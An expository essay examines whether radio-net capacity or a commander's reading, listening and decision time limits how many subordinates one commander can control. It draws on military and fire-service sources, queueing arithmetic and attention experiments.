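# Communication capacity as a limit on how many subordinates one commander can control

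## What it means to treat command as information processing

Span of control is the number of subordinates, human or machine, who report directly to one person. It determines how many supervisors an organisation needs. A hypothetical workforce of 625 people would need four levels of supervisors, 156 people in all, if every supervisor had five subordinates. With twenty-five subordinates each, it would need two levels and 26 supervisors. Wide spans therefore mean fewer supervisors to pay and fewer levels at which someone can drop or distort a message. Armies and emergency services nevertheless tend to recommend narrow spans, between three and seven, and for about a century soldiers and management writers have offered competing reasons why. Zoller and Muldoon (2020), in *Journey of a concept*, describe a decline in research on the subject since the 1970s. The question has become practical again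 for people who supervise several AI agents at once, which are programs that carry out a task in steps and report to a person.

One proposed reason for the limit is communication. Subordinates' reports have to pass through a channel with limited capacity, and then one person has to hear or read them. A report here is a message from a subordinate to a superior about what has happened, where the subordinate's people are or what they need. An order is a message in which the superior directs the subordinate to do something. Military units exchange many of both over a command net, a group of radio stations sharing one frequency, on which only one station can transmit at a time. The communication explanation is mostly about reports, because a single transmission can carry the same order to every station, whereas ten subordinates in ten different situations need to send ten reports.

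### The figures that need explaining

Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, gave the claim its best-known form in *The Soul and Body of an Army* (1921), where he wrote that an ordinary person's brain "finds its effective scope in handling from three to six other brains". The management consultant V. A. Graicunas quoted the passage at length in his chapter of *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937), by Gulick, Urwick and colleagues. Hamilton's argument rests on how often subordinates need their chief, rather than on how the brain works. He argued that a chief who delegates properly to two experienced branch heads will not have enough to do, because they will seldom need to consult him. Three heads will keep him fairly busy, and six will give most bosses a ten-hour day. Hamilton added that a group could be larger where each member had less responsibility, so organisations should work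 towards groups of three near the top and six near the bottom.

According to Rogers's *Span of Control* (1972), a monograph for the US Army War College, Hamilton drew all this from military history and his own experience. The passage is a seasoned officer's judgement, with no count of referrals or hours. Practice outside armies was also much looser. Rogers cites a 1951 American Management Association survey of 141 companies in which the median president had between eight and nine direct subordinates. Among the hundred larger companies, more than half the presidents had nine or more.

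A similar figure is still used in the Incident Command System, which American emergency services use to organise their response to fires, floods and other incidents. *ICS Feature*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives a range of three to seven subordinates for any supervisor and an optimum of no more than five. FEMA's *NIMS Management* calls the ratio of one supervisor to five subordinates a guideline and adds that effective work frequently needs a very different ratio. FEMA also allows the manageable span to vary with the type of incident, the task and the hazards. Its *NIMS Management Characteristic* advises a supervisor with too many subordinates to appoint supervisors beneath them or redistribute people.

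Hamilton's range of three to six subordinates and FEMA's of three to seven agree closely, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two ranges may not be independent. Rogers thinks management writers very likely took their narrow limit from the military, and emergency planners may have done the same.

### Attention as the scarce resource

Treating command as information processing means describing a headquarters by the messages that come in, the time people spend on them and the messages that go out. This description leaves out courage and trust, but it provides quantities that an observer could check with a stopwatch, which Hamilton's remark about brains does not.

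The central idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information consumes its recipients' attention, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the burden of information therefore falls on whoever receives it. In one of the extracts in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he suggests that his friends work out what a newspaper costs them with their reading time included. He also argued that a new unit or computer in an organisation relieves everyone else only if it absorbs more of the information they used to receive than it produces. By that rule, a staff officer helps the commander by reading forty messages and handing over one page, but makes matters worse by forwarding all forty with comments attached.

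Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who spoke alongside Simon, was warier of so much filtering. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reconstructs his reply that organisations need some redundancy, because otherwise a single bottleneck can eliminate information that matters. A commander becomes such a bottleneck when every report must pass through them.

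Jay Galbraith's 1974 paper *Organization Design* names Simon's theory of cognitive limits as its guiding influence and sets out to explain why the form of an organisation depends on the uncertainty of its task. People who understand a task well beforehand can plan it and divide up the work. When they understand it less well, they have to learn as they work, change their plans and tell one another about the changes. The more uncertain the task, the more information decision makers must process during the work to reach a given standard of performance. In a hierarchy, unexpected problems go up to a superior, who may comfortably settle a few a day but be overloaded when they come every few minutes. The organisation can reduce the need to exchange information, for instance by giving units spare time and stocks or making them self-contained, or it can increase its capacity for exchange with better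 information systems or direct contact between units.

On this account, there is no one correct span. A commander may easily control six subordinates in garrison but be unable to control the same six in a fight, because the limit depends on how much information each subordinate has to send. This account fits Hamilton's remark about smaller responsibilities and FEMA's allowance for different incidents better than the idea that span is a fixed property of the brain does.

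The work of processing information depends on more than the volume of messages. Daft and Lengel (1986) kept Galbraith's concept of uncertainty and added equivocality, which arises when people can read the same situation in conflicting ways. Suppose a subordinate reports that the enemy column has halted. It may be out of fuel, or it may be forming up to attack. Five more reports that the column has halted will not settle which, but a short conversation with someone who can see it might. A count of messages will understate the work in such cases.

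### One report, four stages

Suppose a company commander finds a bridge down and has to tell the battalion. The report waits until the net is free, and then an operator transmits it. The battalion commander listens to it or reads it, decides what to do, and replies, which occupies the net again. Handling time is the time the recipient spends on one report, including listening or reading, deciding, and replying. Taking in the words may account for little of that time. Deutsch's list of what attention involves, as Caulfield gives it, includes recognising that something deserves notice, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing and carrying out a response, and learning from the result.

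The slowest stage limits how many exchanges a headquarters can complete. If a report and its reply together occupy a text channel for 40 seconds, the channel can pass 90 exchanges an hour. If the commander takes two minutes to handle each exchange, the headquarters can complete only 30. Doubling the channel's speed would raise its capacity to 180 exchanges an hour, but the headquarters would still complete only 30. If a good staff instead cut the commander's handling time to 20 seconds, the commander could handle 180 exchanges an hour, but the original channel would limit the total to 90.

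Simon described a real case in which a foreign ministry spent money on the wrong stage of communication. Its teletypes fell behind with incoming dispatches whenever world events picked up, so it replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. Apparently no one asked whether the minister and others who received the dispatches could process the larger volume. Dispatches that had waited to be printed would probably now wait to be read.

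Sending a message and taking it in are harder to tell apart with voice, because a subordinate who is speaking occupies both the net and the listener at the same time. An observer therefore cannot conclude from a crowded voice net that a second frequency would help, since one person can hardly follow two speakers at once. The two stages are easier to distinguish with text, because a message can cross the channel in a moment and then sit unread.

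### Two meanings of channel capacity

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, gave channel capacity an exact meaning in 1948. It is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a noisy channel can carry information with an error rate as low as one likes, given suitable coding. For a channel of bandwidth B hertz, on which the signal has S/N times the power of steady random noise, the capacity is

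C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

A channel with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second by Shannon's formula. If a person speaks 150 words a minute, with six characters per word including the space and eight bits per character, the words come to 120 bits per second, or 1/250 of that capacity.

A command net can be full while the radio carries far less information than Shannon's limit allows, because people take up the net's time by talking, pausing, repeating themselves and waiting their turn. In military use, "channel capacity" means the most traffic, in messages or words, that a channel can carry in a given time. This definition is looser than Shannon's but fits the question of span better. Shannon also deliberately left meaning out of his measure, which depends on how improbable a message is, whereas a commander cares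 what the message implies for the next order.

### Why waiting grows faster than traffic

Capacity gives only a ceiling, and delay sets in well below it. The quantity that governs delay is utilisation, the share of available time that a channel or a person is already busy, from 0 to 1. The basic result of queueing theory covers one channel or one person dealing with reports in order of arrival. Reports arrive at random, and the time each one needs follows an exponential distribution, which means many short reports and a few long ones. If u is utilisation, then

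mean wait = u/(1 − u) × mean service time,

where the service time is how long the channel or person spends on one report. The reasoning is short. In the long run a new report finds, on average, u/(1 − u) reports ahead of it, counting the one in progress. Each of those needs one mean service time. The one in progress does too, because with exponential times the minutes already spent on a report say nothing about how many remain.

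At 50 per cent utilisation the mean wait is one service time, at 80 per cent it is four, and at 90 per cent nine. To connect this with span, assume that each subordinate's reports take up a tenth of the time available at some stage:

| Subordinates (assumed: 10 per cent of the time each) | Utilisation | Mean wait, in service times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | grows without limit |

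Going from five subordinates to eight quadruples the wait, and adding a ninth more than doubles it again. Someone running such a headquarters would feel a fairly sharp limit, although nothing has broken and the commander still has a tenth of the hour free. But the formula does not single out five or any other number. If each subordinate took half as much time, sixteen would take up no more of the commander's time than eight do now.

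In the passage that Gulick and colleagues reprint, Hamilton describes a politician who ran Munitions for a time, gave seventeen subchiefs direct access to himself, and nearly died of overwork "through holding up the work of others". Yet Hamilton's advice on group size aims to keep the chief fully occupied. That is the worst case for the subordinates, because they must wait for a chief who has no idle time.

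Real traffic departs from these assumptions in ways that can make waits longer or shorter than the formula predicts. One ambush can prompt four stations to call within the same minute, and such bunching lengthens waits. If all reports take equally long, the mean wait is half the formula's value. The queue also can't grow indefinitely if subordinates wait for an answer to one report before sending the next. The formula gives a long-run average, so a net with light traffic over a whole day can still be overloaded during ten critical minutes. The steep rise in waits near full utilisation is a more reliable prediction than any particular waiting time.

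There are four competing explanations for why one commander can control only a few subordinates. The first is that a shared net fills with traffic while the commander could still take in more. The second is that the commander runs out of time, because one person has only so many minutes an hour to read, listen, decide and reply. The third, from Graicunas, is that the burden comes from relations among the subordinates, which multiply much faster than the number of subordinates. The fourth is that switching attention from one subordinate's situation to another's takes effort, however short the reports are.

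## The case that the radio net sets the limit

A voice net plausibly limits span of control because its stations have to take turns speaking. When two stations talk at once, the others may lose both messages, so a net control station, usually at the headquarters the net serves, decides who speaks next.

That decision depends on precedence, the grade of urgency the sender gives a message. American forces use four grades: flash, immediate, priority and routine. On Marine Corps nets, the net control operator asks the other operators what messages they have waiting and tells the station with the most urgent one to transmit (Noel, 1990, *Performance Study of a Marine Expeditionary Force Radio System*). A station with an even more urgent message may interrupt. Similarly, NFCC's *Effective management of radio communication* tells control room staff in British fire services to give one crew or vehicle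 at a time permission to speak.

Net control can't prevent every collision. In *Tactical Communications* (1979), Hammett, a lieutenant colonel who had recently commanded a division's signal battalion, describes ten stations spread across a brigade's sector. All ten have a clear line of sight to net control, but a hill may stand between two of them. When one transmits, the other can't hear it, assumes the net is free and talks over it. Someone then has to repeat a message, which uses more airtime.

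Nets of this kind were still in everyday use well after Hammett wrote. The Company Leader (2020) reported that FM voice radio was the main means of communication for most units at the National Training Center, the US Army's exercise ground in the Californian desert. Almost every vehicle had a set, so a commander whose radio failed could change vehicles. Watling (2023), in *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, describes the company net as usually a hub with spokes, in which information goes up to the centre and back down to the sections. Neither source measures how much of close combat relies on voice radio, and The Company Leader describes training rather than war.

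### Why reports suffer more than orders

A radio net works better for orders than for reports. Everyone can hear an order at once, but a report occupies the whole net even though it usually concerns only the sender and one recipient. Telephone circuits let many pairs of people talk at the same time, and a listener can interrupt with a question, but an officer with an order for everyone must ring each unit in turn.

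A division with enough telephones could therefore move its reports off the net. Hammett's division had a telephone system that ran over radio links of twelve channels each, with far more capacity than all its nets combined. But the system was hard to keep working, because one circuit from the forward command post to a brigade depended on eleven signal teams. If each team succeeds 96 per cent of the time, the circuit works 0.96¹¹, or 64 per cent, of the time. At 90 per cent per team, that falls to 31 per cent. Command posts also had to disconnect whenever they moved. Allowing for a typical 72 hours of moves, Hammett put availability at 43 per cent in the better case and 16 per cent in the worse. He calculated these figures from assumed success rates, but he also reports that his division's circuits were available about 60 per cent of the time in REFORGER 77, a large exercise in Germany.

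Units lower down also depend on radio. According to *Radio and Wire Diagrams in the Maneuver Battalion*, an army training text, field telephone lines should become a battalion's main means of communication, but the battalion uses its radio nets extensively on the move. Reports therefore go over the radio net during fast manoeuvre, when subordinates are likely to have most to report.

### Twelve stations on one net

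Hammett's main example is a division command net with twelve stations. The operations officer controls it from the forward command post. The others are the commanding general, the main command post, five major commands (three brigades, the division artillery and the support command) and four separate battalions. During intense combat, the net's active time divides up like this:

| Use of the net | Share of active time |
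|---|---|
| Overhead, such as frequency changes and radio checks | 10% |
| Commanding general talking to commanders | 20% |
| Operations officer's broadcasts and orders | 40% |
| Reports and requests from five major commands | 20% (4% each) |
| Four separate battalions | 10% (2.5% each) |

Hammett offers these numbers only as an illustration and says another unit might divide its time differently. The numbers can still show what would happen if a division added more commands.

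If the net is active for the whole hour, the major commands' 20 per cent comes to 720 seconds. Assume that each command sends three reports an hour and that each report takes 30 seconds on the air, so that a command needs 90 seconds. Since reports get only a fifth of the net's time, each 30-second report uses up 150 seconds by the clock. The queueing formula given earlier then produces these waits:

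| Major commands (assumed: three 30-second reports an hour each) | Share of the 720 seconds used | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5% | about 4 minutes |
| 6 | 75% | 7.5 minutes |
| 7 | 87.5% | 17.5 minutes |
| 8 | 100% | grows without limit |

The best argument that the net sets the limit is that the headquarters could not take on an eighth major command, even though the general might have plenty of attention to spare. Reports from eight commands would take up only 12 minutes of the general's hour, not counting time to think and reply.

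The calculation treats the reporting window as a channel that is always open but runs at a fifth of its normal speed. A real net is either free or busy, and a long broadcast can block every report for several minutes. The simplification makes little difference to the result, however. Suppose all traffic, including orders, arrives at random in transmissions averaging 30 seconds and joins one queue, and everything except the major commands' reports still takes up 80 per cent of the hour. The mean wait is then about 6 minutes with five commands and 19.5 minutes with seven.

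The assumptions about traffic make much more difference. The window would hold twelve commands if each sent two reports an hour instead of three, or if each still sent three but the operations officer cut broadcasts from 40 per cent of the time to 30. In Hammett's example, overhead and talk from the top take up 70 per cent of the net, so a headquarters might free considerable time on it by saying less. But the general would probably spend more time talking with commanders if there were more of them, which would leave less time for reports.

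### Reports that have to climb several nets

Waits add up when a report passes through several levels. Hammett follows one from a platoon to the division, through four nets and four command centres. In each command centre, people note the report, mark it on the map, discuss it and decide whether to send it on. If the wait for each net is 4 minutes and each command centre takes 3 minutes (both figures assumed), the division will finish dealing with the report about half an hour after the platoon first tried to send it. Any order in reply then has to come down through the same levels.

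Giving each commander fewer subordinates shortens the queue on each net, but it also adds levels of command, so reports must pass through more nets. On the figures in the table above, a report takes 20 minutes to get through a net with seven commands, counting the wait and the 150 seconds for the report itself. It takes a little over 13 minutes to get through two nets with five commands each. An extra level would therefore save time only if the headquarters in the middle passed the report on within about six minutes.

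### Traffic on real and simulated nets

Hammett assumes a busy net. In *US Army Human Engineering Laboratory Communications Survey*, Phelps and Kupets (1984) analysed recordings of real nets from exercises at the National Training Center. They took one peak hour from each of the command nets of two tank companies, two mechanised infantry companies and a battalion task force. Even in these hours, someone was transmitting only 23.1 to 35.7 per cent of the time, with an average of 29.2 per cent.

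The net had less spare capacity than the silence suggests. An average exchange of messages lasted 34 seconds but included only 19 seconds of transmission, because people paused between transmissions. Phelps and Kupets counted the net as occupied until the exchange was over, and their calculations imply that a caller would find it busy about 47 per cent of the time. Calls also came in bunches. Of 1,781 attempts to transmit, only 1,163 succeeded. The rest suffered from garbling, static, stations talking over each other and other interference.

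Phelps and Kupets calculated, rather than timed, an expected wait of 28 seconds for a net with nine stations. Running their model with eighteen stations that call as often and talk for as long gives about 115 seconds, roughly four times the wait for twice the stations. The channel explanation predicts this kind of steep rise. A two-minute wait could matter a great deal to a platoon under fire, but a company net that can carry eighteen stations with that wait does not explain a limit of five or six subordinates.

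The recordings also suggest that headquarters can crowd their own nets. Phelps and Kupets identified the speakers in three of the five hours. In one of those hours, the company commander used the net much more than anyone else, gave a great deal of direction and got very little back. Call signs and related procedure took up 52 per cent of successful transmission time, even though operators often abbreviated them. Phelps and Kupets estimated that correct procedure would have raised the expected wait from 28 to 49 seconds.

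One result points the other way. The number of successful transmissions was fairly similar in all five hours, roughly 200 to 280, although interference varied widely. Phelps and Kupets thought this might be the most that a single channel could carry of that kind of traffic. If they were right, a net can be full when people are transmitting for less than a third of the hour. But five hours of traffic was too little to tell, and they warned against drawing firm conclusions from it. None of the traffic came from a division net like Hammett's.

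In *Battalion-Level Command and Control at the National Training Center*, Grossman (1994) judged reporting on the battalion task force's command net to be inadequate and recommended simpler reporting. A crowded net could cause the poor reporting, but so could subordinates who are too busy fighting to report or don't know what their commander needs.

Noel's thesis suggests that radio nets might become the limit when jamming blocks some of them. He simulated 24 hours of traffic from 348 users on 60 Marine Corps circuits, each shared by between two and ten stations. Messages averaged a minute and a half, not counting time added to some for multiple recipients, and the mean wait was 2.5 seconds. When he imitated jamming by blocking a tenth of the circuits at a time, for 20 minutes each, the mean wait rose to nearly 11 minutes. Adding seven circuits kept it below 2 seconds under the same jamming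 but required 58 more radios. Noel based the traffic on his own experience because he had no current data, so the waiting times deserve little weight. The simulation still shows how a set of nets with ample capacity on an ordinary day could become overloaded soon after losing part of that capacity.

### How many stations one channel carries

The U.S. Fire Administration's *Voice Radio Communications Guide for the Fire Service* (2016) gives no figure for how many units a channel can carry, though one would expect emergency services to provide one if channels determined span. Under the guide, planners should consider the traffic on each channel and keep some airtime in reserve for unforeseen needs such as a mayday (a firefighter's call for rescue). Complex operations that involve a lot of talking should have their own channel.

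The guide includes a chart of a large incident in which channels largely follow the chain of command. Four fire divisions under one branch share a channel, and three medical groups share another. Both numbers fall within FEMA's range of three to seven subordinates, but the chart only illustrates how an incident might be organised. Planners could just as well have first decided which units to put under one supervisor and then given those units a shared channel.

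A post on a radio hobbyists' forum, *gonna try to explain how radio comms are used on major wildfires*, gives a much higher figure: each division of a large American wildfire typically has one short-range channel serving up to about 20 fire units. The post isn't official guidance, and some of those units may speak through a group leader. If the figure is right, though, one channel can serve nearly three times as many units as FEMA's upper limit for a supervisor. In Firehouse's *The Fire Scene*, a former fire commander likewise describes running numerous companies on one channel at many fires, with crews putting out the fire, searching, ventilating the building and working on the roof.

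Digital radios also limit the size of a net, but for a different reason. The Institute for Defense Analyses studied an army radio network in which sets relay one another's traffic. The sets must also exchange messages to keep the network running, and this overhead led the Army to limit each net to about 30 stations, compared with 800 or more in the network originally envisaged. The limit of about 30 is still far above any recommended span of control.

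More capacity may not help for long if people find more to send. Watling warns that a force that tries to assemble all its information all the time will inevitably saturate its network, because the volume of battlefield data is growing faster than the capacity to move it. He recommends sending urgent and relevant information first and letting the rest wait, much as net control handles messages in order of precedence.

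### Splitting the net

When a radio net gets crowded, armies routinely open another one. *Single-Channel Radio Nets*, another army training text, lists separate brigade nets for command and operations, intelligence, administration and logistics, and fire direction. The Marine Corps Training Command divides an infantry battalion's nets in a similar way. According to Noel, supporting a Marine Expeditionary Force, a formation with its own ground, air and logistics units, requires more than 400 radios on over 140 frequencies.

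Fire departments also separate their traffic by using different channels for functions such as fire attack and search (TriData Corporation, 2003). The same report describes trunked systems, in which a computer finds a free frequency each time someone presses the key to talk. Trunking makes better use of scarce frequencies, but members of the same talk group still have to take turns.

Splitting the net can greatly shorten waits. Suppose Hammett's four separate battalions moved to a second net and the major commands took over the battalions' 10 per cent of the time. The time available to the commands would grow from 720 seconds an hour to 1,080. With seven major commands, the mean wait would fall from 17.5 minutes to a little over two.

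The second net has drawbacks, however. The operations officer would have to send each general order twice, and the battalions would no longer hear the brigades' reports. Adding circuits also adds equipment that can fail. Stokes, in *Communications Training*, a letter about a February 1982 article, complained that staffs on exercises wanted a net or telephone each, although only 60 to 75 per cent of their radio circuits might work at any one time while they were on the move.

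People can also end up on the wrong channel. Carroll County's *Use of Operational Tac Channels*, a fire department order, assigns separate channels to successive structure fires. It explains that crews had confused similar channel numbers and ended up on the wrong ones, causing delays and safety risks. *The Fire Scene* also questions moving everyone else to a new channel when a firefighter is lost.

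Someone must also listen to the second net. Under the U.S. Fire Administration's guide, radio operators handle assigned channels at large incidents, and a manager makes sure someone monitors the channels the commander requires. A division headquarters can probably spare a person for this, but a platoon leader may have nobody. Whoever monitors the second net also has to decide what to pass on to the commander and when to interrupt.

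Fire-service advice on radio discipline treats crowded channels and overloaded listeners as parts of the same problem. NIFC's *Radio Discipline*, a leaflet for wildland firefighters, warns that too much talk can cause necessary messages to be delayed or ignored. The fire chiefs' association, IAFC, says that disciplined communication reduces the risk of overloading the channel and its listeners. A second net would shorten the wait to transmit, but it would not help a commander who had already begun to ignore the radio.

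## The case that the commander's reading and listening time sets the limit

If the commander is already the slowest stage, adding a second radio net only makes reports wait for the commander instead of for the radio. A data link can deliver text much faster than a person can read it. A 100-word report is about 600 characters, or 4,800 bits. A link running at 2,400 bits per second, an assumed and low speed, sends it in two seconds, but an average adult needs about 25 seconds to read it. The link could deliver 1,800 such reports in an hour, while a commander who spent the whole hour reading, without making decisions or replying, could finish about 140.

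### How fast people take in words

The reading speed in that comparison comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300. Textbooks often give 300 as the normal rate, which Brysbaert thinks is too high.

Reading speed also depends on the reader's purpose. Brysbaert cites the reading researcher Ronald Carver, who estimated 138 words a minute for memorising, 200 for learning for a test and 450 for skimming. Carver's figure for ordinary reading was the disputed 300, so his other estimates may also be too high. Still, a commander probably reads more slowly to remember the positions of five companies than to check whether anything has gone wrong.

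Listening to a report takes longer than reading it. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute, so 100 words take 33 to 43 seconds to hear. People can follow faster speech. One review that Brysbaert cites found that comprehension fell slowly up to about 275 words a minute and faster above that, though another study found that listeners understood less of a formal lecture as soon as the experimenters sped it up. On a live net, however, the subordinate sets the pace, and the commander can't skip ahead or go back over a sentence.

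Brysbaert's figures describe ordinary readers. Tired officers in moving vehicles may well read more slowly, though the familiar formats and abbreviations in their reports should speed them up.

### Two voices at once

This limit would be much looser for a commander who could follow two reports at the same time. In the early 1950s, psychologists tested whether people can do this, partly with military listeners and equipment.

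Cherry (1953), in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, recorded one speaker reading two different messages. When he mixed both on one tape, a listener could separate them only with great difficulty, replaying some phrases 10 to 20 times. When he sent one message to each ear, listeners easily repeated either one aloud as they heard it, but took in almost nothing from the other ear. They nearly always noticed if a woman's voice replaced a man's there, but they could not report a single word or say for certain that the language was English. Some could repeat a message with little idea of what it was about.

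Cherry also made up two speeches entirely from newspaper clichés. When the two were mixed on one tape, listeners picked out whole phrases from both in roughly equal numbers and could not tell which speech each phrase came from. Radio procedure also relies heavily on stock phrases, so two nets might be harder to keep apart than two ordinary conversations, although different voices would help.

People have difficulty following two messages at once mainly because of limits in the brain rather than the ear. *Perception and Communication* (Broadbent, 1958) describes an experiment in which two voices asked different questions at the same time and a visual signal told the listener which voice to answer. Listeners did better if they saw the signal before the questions. Seeing it afterwards was no better than having no signal, because they had already lost part of what they heard. Listeners also had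 difficulty when Broadbent interleaved the words of two messages so that no sounds overlapped, a problem that better headphones would not have solved.

Webster and Thompson (1953), in *Some Audio Considerations in Air Control Towers*, came closer to real conditions by having pairs of working air controllers answer messages from six sources in mock control towers. When all six sources were nearly saturated, controllers did better with a separate loudspeaker for each source than with one for all six. Noise of 80 decibels or more made performance worse.

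In an experiment described in Broadbent's book, each message had a call sign from a short list, followed by three words from a large vocabulary. When messages overlapped, listeners identified more call signs in a given time than when messages came one by one, but they repeated no more of the words. Apparently people can notice who is calling on two channels at once but can't take in two reports at once, so sending more reports simultaneously doesn't increase the total amount they take in.

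Moving attention between channels takes little time in itself. In *The Role of Auditory Localization in Attention and Memory Span*, Broadbent (1954) had Royal Navy sailors listen to pairs of digits, one in each ear, and write them down. When the sailors could choose the order, they almost always wrote down all the digits from one ear before any from the other. When he asked for the digits in order of arrival, they did much better with two seconds between pairs than with one. Broadbent inferred that switching to another channel and back takes between one and two seconds. At that rate, 20 such switches an hour would take at most 40 seconds. Remembering what a different subordinate is trying to do may take much longer, but his experiment did not test that.

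### Listening to several nets

According to StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2013), Western tank commanders have commonly dealt with up to five communication nets since the Second World War: the tank's intercom, the net on which they give orders, their superior's net, and the nets for artillery and air support. StrategyPage attributes this to strict discipline and extensive verbal shorthand.

In the recordings that Phelps and Kupets analysed, someone was transmitting for an average of 29 per cent of the peak hour, which gives an idea of how often those voices would overlap. If a commander's own net and the superior's net were both that busy, and their traffic were unrelated (both assumptions), 29 per cent of the speech on the commander's own net would overlap with speech on the superior's. With four other nets equally busy, 75 per cent of it would overlap with speech on at least one of them.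 Artillery and air support nets are presumably silent most of the time, which may be how commanders manage to monitor five nets. The experiments suggest that commanders also manage because they can listen for a call sign on several nets and then attend to only one of them.

Warships have a similar problem. McClimens, Brock and Mintz (2006), in *Minimizing information overload in a communications system utilizing temporal scaling and serialization*, write that US Navy research had identified monitoring several voice streams as a bottleneck. Brock, Wasylyshyn and McClimens, in *Word Spotting in a Multichannel Virtual Auditory Display*, add that this burden hinders the Navy's staffing goals for new ships.

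The remedy they studied was to record incoming messages, speed them up and play them one after another. *Evaluating listeners' attention to and comprehension of serially interleaved, rate-accelerated speech* (2012) cites earlier work in which listeners performed much better with this method than when they heard the messages together. This is good evidence for the recipient's limit, because every message had already reached the ship and performance improved when the researchers changed only how a person heard it. But if listeners can follow 275 words a minute and people normally speak at 150, speeding up the recordings saves at most 45 per cent of the listening time.

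### From minutes to subordinates

These rates make it possible to calculate a span. One report of w words costs its recipient w/v minutes to read at v words a minute, plus d minutes to decide and reply. The sum, w/v + d, is the handling time. A subordinate who sends r reports an hour therefore takes up r × (w/v + d) minutes, and n subordinates create a reporting load, the time per hour that all their reports require, of n × r × (w/v + d). If the commander can spare A minutes an hour for reports, the load cannot exceed A for long, so

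n ≤ A / (r × (w/v + d)).

This example assumes that A, the time available for handling reports, is 20 minutes an hour, since a commander also has to plan, give orders, move about and answer a superior. It also assumes that each subordinate sends four 100-word reports an hour and that the commander takes half a minute to decide and reply to each. Only the reading speed, 238 words a minute, comes from measurement. At that speed a report takes 0.42 minutes to read and 0.92 minutes to handle in total, so each subordinate takes up 3.68 minutes an hour. Dividing 20 by 3.68 gives 5.4, so under these assumptions the commander can control five subordinates, the number FEMA recommends.

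The match with FEMA proves very little, because other reasonable assumptions give very different answers:

| Change from the base case | Handling time (minutes) | Most subordinates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 5 |
| Commander hears reports at 150 words a minute | 1.17 | 4 |
| Commander reads at Carver's memorising rate | 1.22 | 4 |
| Commander takes no time at all to read | 0.50 | 10 |
| Commander takes two minutes to decide and reply (assumed) | 2.42 | 2 |
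| Subordinates send two reports an hour (assumed) | 0.92 | 10 |
| Subordinates send eight reports an hour (assumed) | 0.92 | 2 |
| Commander has 40 minutes an hour for reports (assumed) | 0.92 | 10 |

The formula is more useful for predicting the effect of changes. Halving the number of reports each subordinate sends should double the span, if nothing else changes. Faster reading should help much less, because the commander still needs half a minute to decide and reply. In the base case, that half minute is longer than the time spent reading, so "reading time" is a slightly misleading name for the limit.

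The formula also sets the limit too high, because it lets the commander use every one of the 20 minutes. Reports arrive irregularly, and they queue for a busy commander just as they do for a busy net. If the 20 minutes are spread evenly through the hour, so that each report effectively occupies the commander for three times its handling time, the queueing formula given earlier produces these waits:

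| Subordinates (base case) | Reporting load (minutes an hour) | Utilisation of the 20 minutes | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.55 | about 3 minutes |
| 4 | 14.7 | 0.74 | about 8 minutes |
| 5 | 18.4 | 0.92 | about 32 minutes |
| 6 | 22.1 | over 1 | grows without limit |

A commander has enough time to handle reports from five subordinates, but those reports would wait about half an hour on average. Even if every report took the same amount of time, the wait would be 16 minutes. In a fast-moving fight, the commander could therefore control only three or four subordinates.

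### What overload does to people

The calculation so far assumes that the commander works at a steady rate however long the queue becomes. In *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology* (1960), the psychologist James G. Miller proposed that as information arrives faster, a person's output at first keeps pace, then levels off and finally falls. In his laboratory, people watched arrows change position on a screen and pressed matching buttons while the experimenters increased the pace. Miller listed ways people cope with the excess: leaving items out, making errors, letting items queue, filtering by importance, giving less precise answers, sharing the work among several channels, and giving up.

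A commander can do all of these, and the list is probably more useful than Miller's curve. The curve's eventual fall in output has some experimental support. Alluisi, Muller and Fitts (1957) showed people numerals at increasing speed, and the rate of correct responses levelled off and then declined. Drawing the numerals from a larger set, so that each carried more information in Shannon's sense, had a less clear effect. In a study by Mowbray and Rhoades (1959), practice eventually made people as quick to choose among four lights as between two. Counting reports and minutes is therefore a safer way to estimate span than counting bits, and an experienced commander may handle a familiar kind of report in much less than the average time.

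Tactical games are closer to commanding a battalion than button-pressing tasks are. In the 1960s, Siegfried Streufert and colleagues ran such games and controlled how many messages the players received. As the load rose, players made more decisions that simply responded to the latest message. Decisions that formed part of a longer plan became more common at first but then declined. By the usual account, they peaked at about ten messages in half an hour.

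That is 20 messages an hour, the same number that five subordinates send in the base case. The match is a coincidence, since the rate of four reports an hour from each subordinate is an assumption, and a game's messages may need more or less thought than real ones. But Streufert's results suggest that an overloaded commander may answer every report promptly and appear to be coping, but have stopped doing anything else.

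The best-known historical case is the American army in Vietnam, which Van Creveld covers in "The Helicopter and the Computer", a chapter of *Command in war*. He describes headquarters that demanded more reports and statistics as the means of sending them grew, until they had more than anyone could use. A company commander in a firefight might have the battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter and more senior officers circling higher up, all asking him for information by radio.

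His account supports the view that recipients were the bottleneck, since the Americans had plentiful communications. It also raises a difficulty for the formula, which treats the number of reports as given, because superiors in Vietnam created much of the traffic by asking for it. A commander who has to answer three superiors has less time for subordinates, so demand for reports at one level can reduce how many subordinates a commander at the level below can control.

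### Economists' models of the same limit

Economists have asked how to organise people who can process only so much information in a given time. Roy Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) represents managers as processors that add up numbers, each taking one unit of time to read a number and add it to a running total. One processor needs 40 units to add 40 numbers. Eight processors need eight units, five for each to add five numbers and three to combine their totals in pairs until one remains.

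In this arrangement, the processor that finishes with the grand total adds five of the original numbers itself and receives totals from three others. The others receive two totals, one or none. Radner's model therefore predicts that managers will have different spans and that people near the top will do some of the basic work themselves. An ordinary hierarchy, in which eight people each add five numbers and a ninth only adds up their totals, would take 13 units.

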